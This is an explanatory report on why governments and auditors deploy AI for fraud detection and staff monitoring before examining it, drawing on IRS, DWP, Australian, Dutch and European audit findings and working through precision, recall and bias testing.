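# Why organizations adopt AI as an oversight tool before subjecting AI to oversight

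## What it means to oversee with AI and to oversee AI

Governments, regulators and auditors use artificial intelligence (AI) to look for fraud, misconduct and error. Their systems score tax returns, scan accounting entries and monitor what employees do on office computers. These systems can miss cases they should catch or flag people who have done nothing wrong, so somebody has to check them. Many organizations appear to adopt AI for this work sooner, and on a larger scale, than they check the AI. How true this is depends a good deal on which organizations one looks at and what one counts.

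The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, is a small example. In November 2022 it began work on an AI tool to identify insider threats, meaning employees or contractors who might misuse their access to its computer systems. The IRS had first reported an inventory, its internal list of AI uses, in August 2022, but the tool did not appear there until June 2025, two years and seven months after work on it began. These dates come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. Officials told GAO that some entries came late because the rules on which technologies to list kept changing and word of the rules took time to spread inside the agency.

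The delay shows only that anyone who relied on the inventory to find the agency's AI would have missed a system meant to watch the agency's own staff. Listing a system is just a first step towards checking it, but officials cannot apply their rules on AI to systems they do not know about. GAO gives the date when work on the tool started, not when it first flagged anybody, and a missing entry does not prove that nobody tested the tool. IRS officials also review what the agency's insider-threat tools flag before deciding whether to investigate further.

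### Two directions of oversight

Oversight with AI means using an AI system to monitor people, firms, transactions or other systems. Oversight of AI means examining whether an AI system works, whom it harms, and who can stop it. The insider-threat tool is an example of oversight with AI, while testing how often it flags innocent employees would be oversight of AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes day-to-day oversight of AI as monitoring a system where it operates, detecting risks or failures, and intervening when necessary. Under the framework, organizations should also specify what authority overseers have, such as the power to halt the system.

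An official who reads a case flagged by an AI system and decides whether to pursue it is checking the case, which is not quite the same as checking the system. The official never sees the cases the system failed to flag, and learns little about the system unless someone records how the flagged cases turned out.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), an independent watchdog for the IRS, found that last problem when it audited an earlier IRS monitoring program. *Improvements Are Needed for an Effective User Behavior Analytics Capability* (2022) compared the program's coverage with a list of 351 IRS systems holding tax or personal information and found that 234 of them, or 67 percent, were missing. The auditors also reviewed 229 incidents from March 2020 to December 2021. The analysts had handled the incidents properly and had forwarded 109 of them to TIGTA's investigators.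 The IRS had recorded feedback on only three of the 109, so the team running the program did not know whether it was producing credible leads. The IRS replied that the main source of such feedback was TIGTA itself, which passed its information to the agency's personnel office. The office that flagged incidents was therefore separate from the offices that knew the outcomes.

This program may or may not be connected to the tool that GAO dates to November 2022. TIGTA had already audited it once before, in 2020, so such systems are sometimes examined. But six years after the IRS began building the program in fiscal year 2016, its operators still lacked the information they needed to judge their own leads.

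### Who can demand what, and from whom

An audit office, or supreme audit institution, is a state's independent external auditor. In the United States, this is GAO. The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* lets GAO's head, the Comptroller General, obtain the agency records an audit requires. If an agency withholds a record, the Comptroller General can write to the head of the agency, who has 20 days to respond. The Comptroller General can then report the refusal to the President and Congress and, after another 20 days, sue in federal court. Exceptions include records of activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

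GAO has less authority outside government. It can subpoena a private party only for records it already has access to by law or by that party's agreement. This matters for AI because contractors supply much of it. About 80 percent of the IRS's AI use cases in June 2025 involved some contracting. The subpoena provision also covers records and does not mention testing a live system.

An inspector general is an independent investigator and auditor attached to one agency or department. The Congressional Research Service (2026) counts 70 statutory inspector general offices and notes that they hire their own staff and report directly to Congress. The U.S. Code's *Authority of Inspector General* entitles inspectors general to timely access to all records available to their agency, whatever other laws provide, unless Congress has expressly limited an inspector general's access. It also allows them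 to subpoena documents and data, and to request information from other federal, state and local agencies.

Regulators oversee the firms in an industry from outside, using powers granted by statute. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom, is a typical regulator except that the firms it oversees are themselves overseers. To find out how the six largest audit firms approve the software they use in audits, it sent each of them an information request, met them to discuss the answers, read their policies and looked at a small sample of tools.

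Internal audit is the unit inside an organization that checks its controls and reports to its board or head. On the board's authority, it can normally ask for anything within the organization, but its power over outside suppliers is limited to what their contracts allow. Private audit firms examine a company's accounts for a fee and sign an opinion on them. They can ask the client for whatever records and explanations they need to form that opinion, and can qualify or withhold it if the client refuses. They are ordinarily concerned only with AI systems that affect the accounts.

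### Three gaps that look alike

The oversight gap is the difference between how much an organization uses AI for oversight and how much anyone examines that AI. People apply the idea to at least three situations, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

An agency may use AI without examining it. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organizations about their AI. They reported 433 systems that they were using or had used, and said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of them. They had listed only 5 percent in the government's public Algorithm Register. These self-reported figures cover all kinds of government AI, not just fraud detection or staff monitoring.

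An external overseer may use AI in its own work without examining AI in the bodies it oversees. The European Court of Auditors, which audits the European Union's finances, may be an example. Its *Artificial Intelligence strategy 2026-2030* reports that half its staff had access to a general-purpose AI tool by November 2025 and that all staff were to have one by early 2026. The strategy also sets the goal of acquiring the skills to audit AI systems "when our auditees start to deploy them", which implies that deployment has yet to begin. However, the foreword to EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), a joint audit by European audit offices, describes public authorities across Europe as already moving from pilots to full-scale use.

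Still, the comparison is a little unfair. An office can hand out chatbot licences in a few weeks, but learning to audit an algorithm takes much longer, so even an office that took both jobs seriously would likely move faster on the first. And in the EUROSAI audit, audit offices did examine AI in government. Gareth Davies, head of the UK's National Audit Office, said in the INTOSAI Journal's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Auditing* that auditors are adopting AI and must also scrutinize the AI that governments use.

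Audit offices may also use too little AI for such a gap to open. In *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Heyaca and Pallotta (2026) drew on consultations with 15 institutions and found that adoption was still at an early stage, with few pilots becoming tools in regular use. By the definition above, an office that neither oversees with AI nor oversees AI has no gap, so the absence of a gap does not show that an office is doing well.

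Finally, an overseer may fail to examine its own tools. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) looked into this problem at six audit firms. All six had some process for certifying a tool before release, which included testing that its outputs were reliable, although some had no formal written policy. After release, firms mostly tracked how many teams used the popular tools, typically for licensing purposes, and none formally monitored how the tools affected audit quality. The firms described their practice in 2024, which may have changed since. The FRC (2025) published its first guidance on AI in audit alongside the review, and the Dutch financial markets regulator followed in December with the AFM's *12 building blocks for controlled use of auditing tools* (2025).

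It is less obvious who examines the tools of a public audit office, because its work depends on its independence. The European Court of Auditors has an internal steering committee for AI, and an outside body, the European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees its AI systems as market surveillance authority.

The same difficulty arises for companies that build advanced AI. Researchers in the field of scalable oversight study how to supervise AI whose work people cannot fully check on their own, often by using other AI to help. An AI overseer, a system that judges, criticizes or monitors another AI's work, is therefore both a tool of oversight and another AI system that needs examining.

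### Earlier in time, or greater in extent

The claim that organizations adopt AI for oversight "before" they oversee AI can mean that they start using a system first and examine it later, or never. It can also mean that, at a given moment, they use more AI than they examine. Both are often true, but one can be true without the other. Suppose an agency tests every new system before launch but still uses fifty old ones that nobody ever tested. It uses far more AI than it has examined, even though it examined every recent system before using it.

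Showing which came first requires three dates for the same system: when it first affected a real case, when it was first tested, and when someone independent first reviewed it. The IRS case provides none of these, only the dates when work started and when the system was listed. The evidence from the British audit firms is better but mixed. The firms certify tools before release, which is the reverse of the pattern. But the FRC also found older tools that were in use before the formal certification process existed, some of which had still not been through it. The firms said they had tested these tools when they introduced them, but had documented the tests less formally.

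Showing a difference in extent requires two counts over the same set of systems, one of how many the organization uses for oversight and one of how many of those someone has tested for accuracy and harm. The Dutch figures come closer to this than most, but they include 167 systems that were still experimental, and an agency might reasonably wait to weigh the risks until an experiment looks worth continuing. That cannot explain the whole result, because if "more than half" refers to all 433 systems, at least 217 had no such weighing, and at least 50 of those were not experimental. A count taken at one moment also cannot show whether the organizations examined the other systems, whose risks were weighed, before putting them to use or only later.

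### What counts as AI

All of these counts depend on the definition of AI, which changes. Some of what is called AI in this debate is a fixed rule, such as "flag any employee who opens a relative's tax file". Some is ordinary statistics, such as a regression model, which estimates an outcome by weighting factors in past data. GAO noted that US government guidance required agencies to list every regression model, however simple, in their inventories in 2023 and dropped the requirement in 2024. The IRS also deleted entries that it had mistakenly labeled as AI.

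How long an organization has used AI also depends on the definition. TIGTA's *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* (2024) defines AI generally as computing systems that "learn" to improve their performance, and dates the IRS's work with "AI-like technology" to 2008. Counting from that year gives the agency some fourteen years of use before its first inventory, but the lag is far shorter if only recent systems count. The British figures have a similar weakness, because the FRC's review includes both plain data analytics, which the firms have used for years, and newer tools that use machine learning.

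The effect on a measured gap can be large. Suppose an agency has 20 simple regression models and 10 systems that learn from data, and has tested only eight of the learning systems. If its inventory must include the regression models, it has tested 8 of 30 systems, or 27 percent. If the rules then exclude them, the share rises to 8 of 10, or 80 percent, even though the agency has done no additional testing and may still be using the regression models to decide whom to investigate.

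## How a fraud-detection model works and what checking it takes

A fraud-detection system can fail at several points, and testing one reveals little about the others. The system that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses to screen requests for benefit advances is convenient to follow from start to finish because much of its design is public. People who make a new claim for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, can ask for an advance to support them until their first payment. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of the system, the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25. It used to make every claimant attend an appointment first. Since May 2022, it has used a machine learning model to pick out suspicious requests, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments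 due to fraud and error* (2025).

### From past cases to new flags

Developers train a model like this on past cases, each with a label recording whether it was fraud. DWP explained in a data protection assessment that it had trained the model on older claims that a fraud investigator had already judged. It also listed the risk that such data contain biases and mistakes. If investigators looked harder at one kind of claim, they will have found more fraud there, and the model will score that kind of claim as riskier than it is. To detect this, an examiner needs to know why each past case was investigated, who decided the outcome, and whether an appeal overturned it.

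In training, an algorithm finds which combinations of claim characteristics were associated with fraud in the past. It can fit the quirks of the old cases so closely that the model performs poorly on new ones. Developers therefore keep some cases out of training, preferably the most recent, and record how the model performs on them.

The finished model gives each new request a probability of being fraudulent. About 30 percent of the requests scored at 30 percent should turn out to be fraud, and anyone who has kept the scores and outcomes can check whether they do. The scores can be much too high or too low even when they rank requests in roughly the right order.

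DWP sends requests that score above a threshold to a caseworker and pauses payment in the meantime. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but gives staff many more honest requests to review. An examiner needs a dated log of every change to the threshold, since a jump in the share of correct flags may mean only that somebody raised it.

The caseworker reviews the evidence and decides whether to pay. Someone who knows that a computer flagged a request may be more likely to refuse it, so DWP does not tell caseworkers the score, or even that the model made the referral. It also mixes in control requests. Comparing decisions on the flagged and control requests, and having a second person decide some cases from scratch, would show whether reviewers are exercising judgment.

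Finally, DWP feeds the outcomes back into the algorithm, so a caseworker's mistake becomes a training label for the next version. The National Audit Office pointed out that the department must therefore keep reassessing whether the model treats people fairly. That requires saving each version of the model with its training data and test results.

DWP judges the model's referrals by caseworkers' decisions, counting a referral as correct if the caseworker refused payment. If a caseworker refused an honest applicant who could not find the right documents, DWP would count that as a success for the model. Successful appeals would expose some of these errors, but only among people who appealed.

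### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an agency receives 1,000,000 claims and 2 percent of them are fraudulent. Its model has a recall of 80 percent, meaning that it flags 80 percent of the frauds, and it also flags 5 percent of the honest claims. These numbers are invented, but they produce the following results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraudulent | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
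| Honest | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 65,000 | 935,000 | 1,000,000 |

The model's precision, the share of flagged claims that are truly fraudulent, is 16,000 out of 65,000, or about 25 percent. In general:

precision = (fraud rate × recall) ÷ [(fraud rate × recall) + ((1 − fraud rate) × false positive rate)]

The false positive rate is the share of honest claims that the model flags. With the numbers above, the formula gives 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.049), or 0.246.

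Three flags in four are wrong because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so flagging even a small percentage of honest claims produces more wrong flags than correct ones. If 10 percent of claims were fraudulent, 64 percent of the same model's flags would be correct. A supplier's test results may therefore not hold for an agency where fraud is less common than in the test data.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure for the same reason. The model classifies 94.7 percent of the claims correctly, but a system that never flagged anything would classify 98 percent correctly while detecting no fraud.

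Raising the threshold reduces false positives but makes the model miss more fraud. Suppose the agency raises it until the model flags only 2 percent of honest claims, and recall falls to 60 percent. Precision rises to 38 percent and false positives fall to 19,600, but the model now misses 8,000 frauds. Which setting is better depends on what a missed fraud costs and what a wrongful flag does to the person flagged.

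### What the system's own results leave out

The agency in the example can work out the model's precision by investigating the flagged claims, but it cannot work out recall that way. Its records would show 65,000 flags and 16,000 confirmed frauds whether the model had missed 4,000 frauds or 40,000. In the second case, recall would be 29 percent.

Retraining can make this worse. If the agency treats every unflagged claim as honest, it adds 4,000 frauds to the training data with the wrong label, and the next version will tend to pass similar claims. If the agency leaves unflagged claims out, the model learns only from the kinds of claim it already flags. Either way, a new type of fraud can go undetected through several rounds of retraining.

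The remedy is to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims. The 4,000 missed frauds make up 0.43 percent of the 935,000 unflagged claims, so a check of 5,000 would find about 21. The count would vary by chance, falling between 12 and 30 in about 19 samples out of 20. Each fraud found represents 187 frauds among all the unflagged claims, so the agency would estimate that it had missed between 2,200 and 5,600. The check therefore measures the miss rate only to within roughly 40 percent, but that is enough to place recall between about 74 and 88 percent and to rule out the 40,000. Halving the uncertainty would require checking four times as many claims.

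A manager might put off the random check because the same 5,000 investigations, used on flagged claims, would uncover about 1,230 frauds. The random check produces an estimate but finds about 1,200 fewer frauds, and nearly 5,000 honest people have to prove their honesty. A fraud unit judged by the money it recovers will look worse in any year it does the check properly.

DWP sends caseworkers a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, partly to monitor missed fraud, but it has not said how large the sample is or how many frauds it contained. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025), Peter Schofield, the department's most senior official, told MPs that the department had no formal random enquiry program to measure what proportion of advance requests were fraudulent. It instead inferred the level from broader fraud statistics, and its estimate for 2024–25, between £0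 and £60 million, is too wide to show how much fraud the model misses.

The IRS has a better source in its National Research Program, which coordinates audits that give a statistically valid picture of taxpayers' compliance. The agency's older formula for scoring individual returns depends on those audits, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025). But in the 2019 filing season, the IRS began piloting AI to choose the program's sample, and GAO later found that the agency had not finished documenting the models, FedScoop reported.

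### The tests a full examination needs

Checking a sample of unflagged cases is the test that agencies have most reason to avoid, but a full examination needs others too:

- Random sampling of flagged and unflagged cases, to estimate precision and recall.
- Error rates by group. In the example, suppose 50,000 of the honest claimants are over 60 and the model flags 15 percent of them. Everyone else needs a rate of only about 4.5 percent for the overall figure to stay at 5 percent, so the average hides the problem.
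- Reviewers' behavior. Examiners compare how staff decide flagged and control cases, and how often two people reach the same decision on the same evidence.
- Drift, which is a change over time in the relationship between a model's inputs and its predictions. Fraudsters change their methods and legislatures change the rules, so a test done before launch goes out of date.
- Comparison with a simpler method, such as a fixed rule, the previous procedure or random selection. The comparison has to use the same definition of fraud and the same amount of staff time.

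DWP's Targeted Case Review, a program that checks existing Universal Credit claims, shows the trouble with that last test. The program mostly uses simple rules to choose claims, and in 2024–25 its reviewers found 20 percent of them incorrect. A random sample of claims for the department's annual fraud statistics had an error rate of 24 percent, so the targeting appeared to be worse than chance. DWP told the National Audit Office that the two figures were not really comparable, because the annual exercise counts any error of 10p or more while the reviews look for larger ones. It had separately concluded that targeting found around 12 percentage points more error.

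The program also reviews some claims at random, which makes them the natural comparison group, provided reviewers apply the same standard to both groups. The issue is more pressing now that DWP is testing an AI model to choose claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

### What DWP's tests showed

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the advances system, covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. Its main finding is that the model is 2.9 times more effective than random selection at identifying fraudulent requests. DWP compared the share of high-risk requests that caseworkers confirmed as fraud with the share in a random sample of high- and low-risk requests. It describes the two kinds as combined "in equal proportions", which must mean that it sampled both at the same rate, because if half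 the sample were high-risk, the ratio could not exceed 2.

A ratio of 2.9 is evidence that the model does better than chance, but it is a poor guide to how often its flags are correct. The model in the invented example is 12 times better than random selection, yet three-quarters of its flags are wrong. If 2 percent of advance requests were fraudulent, a ratio of 2.9 would mean that about 6 percent of DWP's flags were correct. The top of the department's range, £60 million, is 7.5 percent of the money it advanced. If 7.5 percent of requests were fraudulent, about 22 percent of flags would be correct. The 22 percent figure is rough because the £60 million includes honest errors and a share of money is not a share of requests. DWP could resolve the uncertainty by publishing the model's precision.

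For the fairness analysis, DWP calculated two ratios for each group. The first compares how often the model referred the group's requests with how often it referred a comparison group's. The second compares how often the two groups' referrals were correct, meaning that a caseworker refused payment.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---:|---:|
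| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |

The results for people aged 55 to 65 are the clearest sign of a fault. The model referred their requests 2.8 times as often, and those referrals were correct little more than half as often, so this group received at least 2.8 times as many mistaken referrals per request. The referral ratio for people over 65 was 49, but they made up only 0.1 percent of the data and DWP advised caution.

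The results for nationality are harder to interpret. A flag on a non-UK national was about as likely to be correct as a flag on a UK national, which is fair by one standard. But non-UK nationals received more than twice as many mistaken referrals per request. When fraud rates differ between two groups' requests, an imperfect model generally cannot equalize both measures. DWP added that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a high fraud rate among a group's requests does not show that real members of that group commit more fraud.

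The IMA (2026), an independent body that monitors the rights of European citizens in the UK, visited DWP and was satisfied that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. That does not explain away the ratio of 2.27, because a model can refer one nationality more often without using nationality if other details of a claim correlate with it.

DWP classed the result for couples as good because both ratios were below 1. This seems too generous. The model referred couples almost as often as single people, but its referrals of couples were only about a quarter as likely to be correct.

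The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of unfair treatment and that it should keep using the model, but retrain it. It stressed that a person always makes the decision and that flagged applicants whose requests were approved typically waited one extra day. The National Audit Office observed that flagged applicants must also find and supply more evidence, a burden that falls disproportionately on the groups the model refers too often. It also noted that DWP had been able to test only one of the nine characteristics protected by equality law, age, because too few flagged claimants had answered its optional questions about the others. DWP estimated that the model had saved £4.4 million in three years, but had no estimate of what the model cost.

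DWP tested for bias while developing the model, according to its data protection assessment. It carried out a fairness analysis in early 2024, nearly two years after launch, but declined to publish it in case doing so weakened the fraud control. After a campaign group obtained the analysis, Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that it had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP first published detailed results itself in July 2025, after pressure from a parliamentary committee.

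Basic figures are still hard to get. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, what proportion were upheld, and how the rates varied by protected characteristic. DWP's reply in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) gave none of the rates and said that it did not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That may well be accurate, since the advances model refers requests to caseworkers.

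### How the IRS tested its models, and when it stopped

The IRS models that TIGTA examined in its report of May 19, 2025, by contrast, learn mostly from current tax returns, without labels from past audits. Two of them estimate each line of a return from the other lines and raise the risk score as the reported figure departs from the estimate. Learning this way avoids copying past auditors' habits and lets the models adapt to each new year's returns. But an unusual return may be correct, and only an audit can establish whether it is.

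TIGTA reviewed four models. One recommends up to three issues for an auditor to examine on individual returns that the IRS has already selected. Another, still a pilot, would select which individual returns to audit. A third helps choose corporate returns, from companies with assets of $10 million to $250 million, for new auditors to work on. The last looks for risky returns among large partnerships.

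The IRS did a fair amount of testing before it put models into use. It compared the issue-recommending model with manual screening in a controlled trial. In a pilot of the selection model, it found that the model would bring in more tax per hour of audit work but also raise the no-change rate, the share of audits that end without any adjustment. That rate is roughly the share of flags that were wrong, so the model would have put more compliant taxpayers through an audit. The IRS held back because of these findings, and managers had not decided to deploy the model.

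The IRS tested the other two models less thoroughly. It checked the corporate model against past audit results before deploying it in March 2021, but did not run a randomized trial, which its staff called the highest standard. It tested the partnership model without a pilot.

There is little evidence of how the models performed after deployment. The division using the corporate model had no specific data on the outcomes of the audits it led to. The partnership model had no results yet because none of its audits had closed. The IRS had selected 82 partnership returns, with average assets of more than $10 billion, and audits of this kind can take years. Even when all 82 are finished, they will give only a rough estimate of how often such audits produce a change. If half do, the margin of error will be about 11 percentage points either way.

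TIGTA concluded that the IRS lacked sufficient processes to determine whether its models met their objectives or performed better than the methods they replaced. Some of the remedies TIGTA suggested would need no extra audits. When auditors add an issue that the model did not recommend, and that issue leads to more tax, the IRS learns something about what the model misses, though only within returns already chosen for audit. Following an earlier GAO recommendation, the IRS was also reviewing a sample of returns that its partnership model had rated as free of risk.

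An internal AI assurance team reviewed the three deployed models between August and November 2024, while TIGTA's audit was under way. The corporate model had been deployed three and a half years earlier. It is unclear whether the audit prompted the reviews.

The IRS agreed to draw up a plan for measuring the models' performance and correcting drift, subject to staffing and new guidance from the Treasury. Staffing soon became a constraint because the research office that helped build several of the models lost 63 employees who had worked on AI. GAO also found that the agency's inventory stated no benefit for more than a quarter of its AI use cases, so an examiner has no target to measure them against.

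## What auditors found inside government agencies

Tests like DWP's cover a single model. To learn whether an agency examines its AI in general, auditors have to look across many systems. They usually count the systems and ask for the records each one should have, such as a risk assessment or monitoring results. Audit offices have done this in the Netherlands, Australia and the United States, and twelve European audit offices have jointly compared how ready their governments are for AI. They found much AI that agencies had not assessed or were not monitoring. They learned much less about whether agencies assess and monitor AI used for oversight any less than other AI.

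### Systems missing from the lists

GAO audited the IRS from April 2024 to March 2026. It compared the agency's AI inventories from 2022 to 2025, checked them for gaps and inconsistent dates, and interviewed the officials responsible. According to GAO, the inventory grew from 10 use cases (applications of AI to a single task) in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025.

Much of the twelvefold increase in the IRS's AI inventory, from 10 use cases to 126, reflects an incomplete earlier count. The IRS started 84 of the 126 between June 2022 and June 2025, so the other 42 were already under way when it reported only 10. Based on those figures, its use of AI roughly tripled.

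GAO also reported each use case's purpose and whether it was in operation. Some figures below were calculated by subtraction from its totals.

| Purpose | In development | In operation | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Operational efficiency | 45 | 14 | 59 |
| Tax compliance and fraud detection | 25 | 18 | 43 |
| Taxpayer services | 7 | 17 | 24 |
| Total | 77 | 49 | 126 |

The IRS is building more AI for oversight than the 43 systems it categorizes under compliance and fraud. It lists six other tools under efficiency, two that look for insider threats and four that rank tax returns and other work by priority. Including them brings the total to 49, or 39 percent of the inventory.

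The June 2025 inventory left out some systems altogether. The IRS's criminal investigators had several AI tools, supplied by contractors, that gather online information to help build criminal cases, and none were listed. The investigators told GAO that federal rules on listing commercial tools had been unclear and that they planned to add seven use cases. The IRS also left out the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities. IRS officials said they had not known that ID.me was using AI.

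GAO found these omissions by following leads, not by random sampling, so its work gives no estimate of how many others there are. There could be quite a few, since a procurement official said the IRS had still not examined thousands of contracting documents for signs of AI.

Even a listed system can be hard to keep track of. One entry covered a model that the IRS had developed to choose tax returns for research audits. Two other units now use it to choose taxpayers to audit based on their risk of noncompliance. GAO wanted separate entries for the three uses because each affects different taxpayers and may carry different risks. The IRS disagreed, arguing that all three had a similar goal. For nearly 10 percent of its use cases, the agency did not record whether they were active, or whether they were in development or already operating. Anyone deciding which systems to examine first would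 need that information.

The public sees only about half of the IRS's AI inventory because the agency marked 65 of its 126 use cases as too sensitive to publish or as exempt research. FedScoop reported that the Treasury's next public inventory listed 61 IRS uses, up from 49 a year earlier.

The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) had no central inventory of its AI, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025). In May 2024 it gave the auditors a list of 43 models it had built and was running. The list included the models' names and when they ran, but not their purpose or the data they used. In September the ATO told the auditors that its only other AI was eight approved generative AI tools, an assistant on its website and some uses in call centres.

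A month later, the ATO told a parliamentary committee that it had also used AI, starting in 2016, to process 36 million documents and identify entities of interest and the relationships between them. It had since retired those models. But in January 2025 it told the auditors that it was using commercial software that included AI to extract intelligence from large volumes of data. The most likely explanation is that nobody at the ATO knew about all the AI it was using. The auditors concluded that it did not have enough central visibility of its AI to govern it effectively.

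### Use before assessment

The Dutch survey is the broadest of these audits. It found that organizations had not weighed the risks of more than half their systems, but how serious that is depends on which systems those were. Besides the 167 experiments, the 433 systems included 141 that organizations had terminated, according to *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*, the Netherlands Court of Audit's summary of the survey. That leaves about 125 in use.

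The audit office's summary does not make clear whether "more than half" refers to all 433 systems or only to those in use. If it refers to all 433, every system without such a weighing could have been an experiment or no longer in use. If it refers only to the systems in use, at least 63 were running without one.

Most of the organizations also used little or no AI. Fourteen used none, 15 were only experimenting, and 32 of the 40 that used it had at most three systems. The police had the most, with 23.

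The same audit office had audited nine government algorithms against a set of basic requirements in 2022, and only three met them all. Nine selected algorithms cannot represent the hundreds in use, but the office assessed each one itself rather than relying on what organizations reported.

The Australian figures are harder to dismiss because all 43 of the ATO's models were in production. Since January 2022, the ATO has required staff to assess the ethics of any new or significantly changed work with data, including AI. Staff check the project against six principles, such as privacy and human supervision, and record how they will reduce any risks. By August 2024, the ATO had completed two assessments, which together covered 11 of the models. The other 32, or 74 percent, had no completed assessment.

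The ATO deployed 14 of the 43 models between July 2023 and May 2024, at least eighteen months after the requirement took effect. Only 11 of the 43 had a completed assessment, so at least three of these recent models were running without one. Some of the 32 models without a completed assessment may be older than the requirement.

The ATO concluded in August 2021 that its data ethics assessment was not enough for AI, and it developed a second assessment specifically for models. Only two models had been through the new assessment by August 2024. The timing helps explain the low number, since the ATO piloted the assessment until August 2023 and did not add it to its standard template until a year later.

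The most recent evidence on the IRS comes from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), whose November 2024 evaluation urged the agency to speed up its governance of AI. The official listing shows two of the evaluation's recommendations as open. One concerns identifying access to outside internet platforms, under the Treasury's guidance on generative AI. TIGTA issued *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices* on September 24, 2026, according to Targeted News Service.

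This second report covered high-impact systems, the US government's category for AI that requires specific risk management practices. TIGTA looked for records of how the IRS had checked the quality of the data behind five use cases. Bracken (2026) reported in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* that one use case had documents describing numerous testing procedures and the other four had no testing documents. Managers said that staff had checked the data but had not prioritized documenting or standardizing the checks.

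Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, reported that the IRS had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them. The agency agreed to complete impact assessments for the high-impact systems it had already deployed, and gave November 2026 as the date.

### Monitoring after launch

Models drift, so they need to be monitored after deployment. The Australian auditors found no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for the 14 recently deployed models. The ATO was working on an agency-wide approach, which it planned to have in place by December 2026.

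The ATO said none of its 43 models makes a fully automated decision, but 13 trigger automatic actions. Seven select cases for compliance action. Eleven send "nudges", such as a message warning people filling in their tax returns that their work expenses are outside the expected range. If one of these models became less accurate, it could pick the wrong cases or warn the wrong people for some time before anybody noticed.

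The ATO had done more to oversee the models it uses to check claims for work expenses. It had assessed two possible biases and done some monitoring. But it had not reported results from before it introduced the models, so the monitoring could not show what difference the models made.

Dutch organizations did not know whether 35 percent of the systems they were using (about 44, if 125 were in use) met expectations. In some cases they had never set any goals. They were more confident about the systems they had terminated, reporting that 82 of the 141 had worked as well as expected or better. They had dropped some of these because they lacked the capacity to develop them further.

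The joint European audit found a similar weakness across countries. Between May 2024 and December 2025, the twelve audit offices gathered answers to more than 92 questions on nine topics, from national strategy to government AI projects. EUROSAI reported that all the countries had a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines. Many governments reported productivity gains from their projects but did not consistently monitor or evaluate them. Their performance measures often focused more on efficiency than on risk or how well the models worked. The audit concluded that implementation was "advancing faster than governments' ability to prove and compare impact."

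This comes close to describing the oversight gap for whole governments, but the evidence is fairly coarse. The audit offices were studying national preparedness, and a government can be badly prepared overall but still have examined its fraud-detection models carefully, or the reverse. Some offices could not get answers to every question, and the coordinators had to fit open-ended answers from very different administrations into common categories. One of the national reports behind the exercise dates from April 2023, before the joint audit began.

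### Whether examination is catching up

The Australian National Audit Office collected figures on AI use while auditing the accounts of government bodies. In the year to June 2024, 56 bodies reported using AI, up from 27 the year before. Of those 56, 36 had internal policies governing AI, and 15 had policies on assurance, meaning how to check that it works as it should.

The year before, about 12 of the 27 bodies using AI (44 percent) had a governance policy. The number with a policy then tripled while the number using AI doubled, so a larger share had one. But the number using AI without a policy also rose, from about 15 to 20. A report could accurately say either that the rules were catching up or that more of the government was using AI without its own rules.

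Writing a policy also takes less effort than carrying out the checks it requires. The ATO had made its ethics assessments mandatory but had not completed them for most of its models. Most of the 56 bodies were using AI for research, IT administration, or data and reporting, so these figures provide little information about fraud detection.

Under a 2024 policy, the IRS put every AI use case through a central review, with more thorough reviews for riskier uses. It suspended these reviews in March 2025 as federal guidance changed, and left oversight to the units using the AI. Around the same time, it stopped checking the quality of entries in its AI inventory because it had lost staff. GAO later found at least one fault in each of 62 entries. In February 2026, the IRS brought back independent review, but only for certain aspects of high-impact systems.

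### How much the audits prove

The objection that many systems are still experiments applies to the IRS inventory as well as the Dutch total, since 61 percent of the IRS's use cases were in development. It does not apply to the ATO, whose models were all in production, or explain why assessments were unfinished for high-impact systems the IRS had already deployed.

Missing records are a bigger problem for drawing conclusions, because they are only weak evidence that nobody tested a system. The IRS managers who said their staff had checked the data may well have been right, and the British audit firms may have tested the older tools for which they kept only informal records. But without a record, people outside the team cannot tell what the check covered, and the next team cannot repeat it when the data change. Missing records are stronger evidence that nobody independent had reviewed the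 tests.

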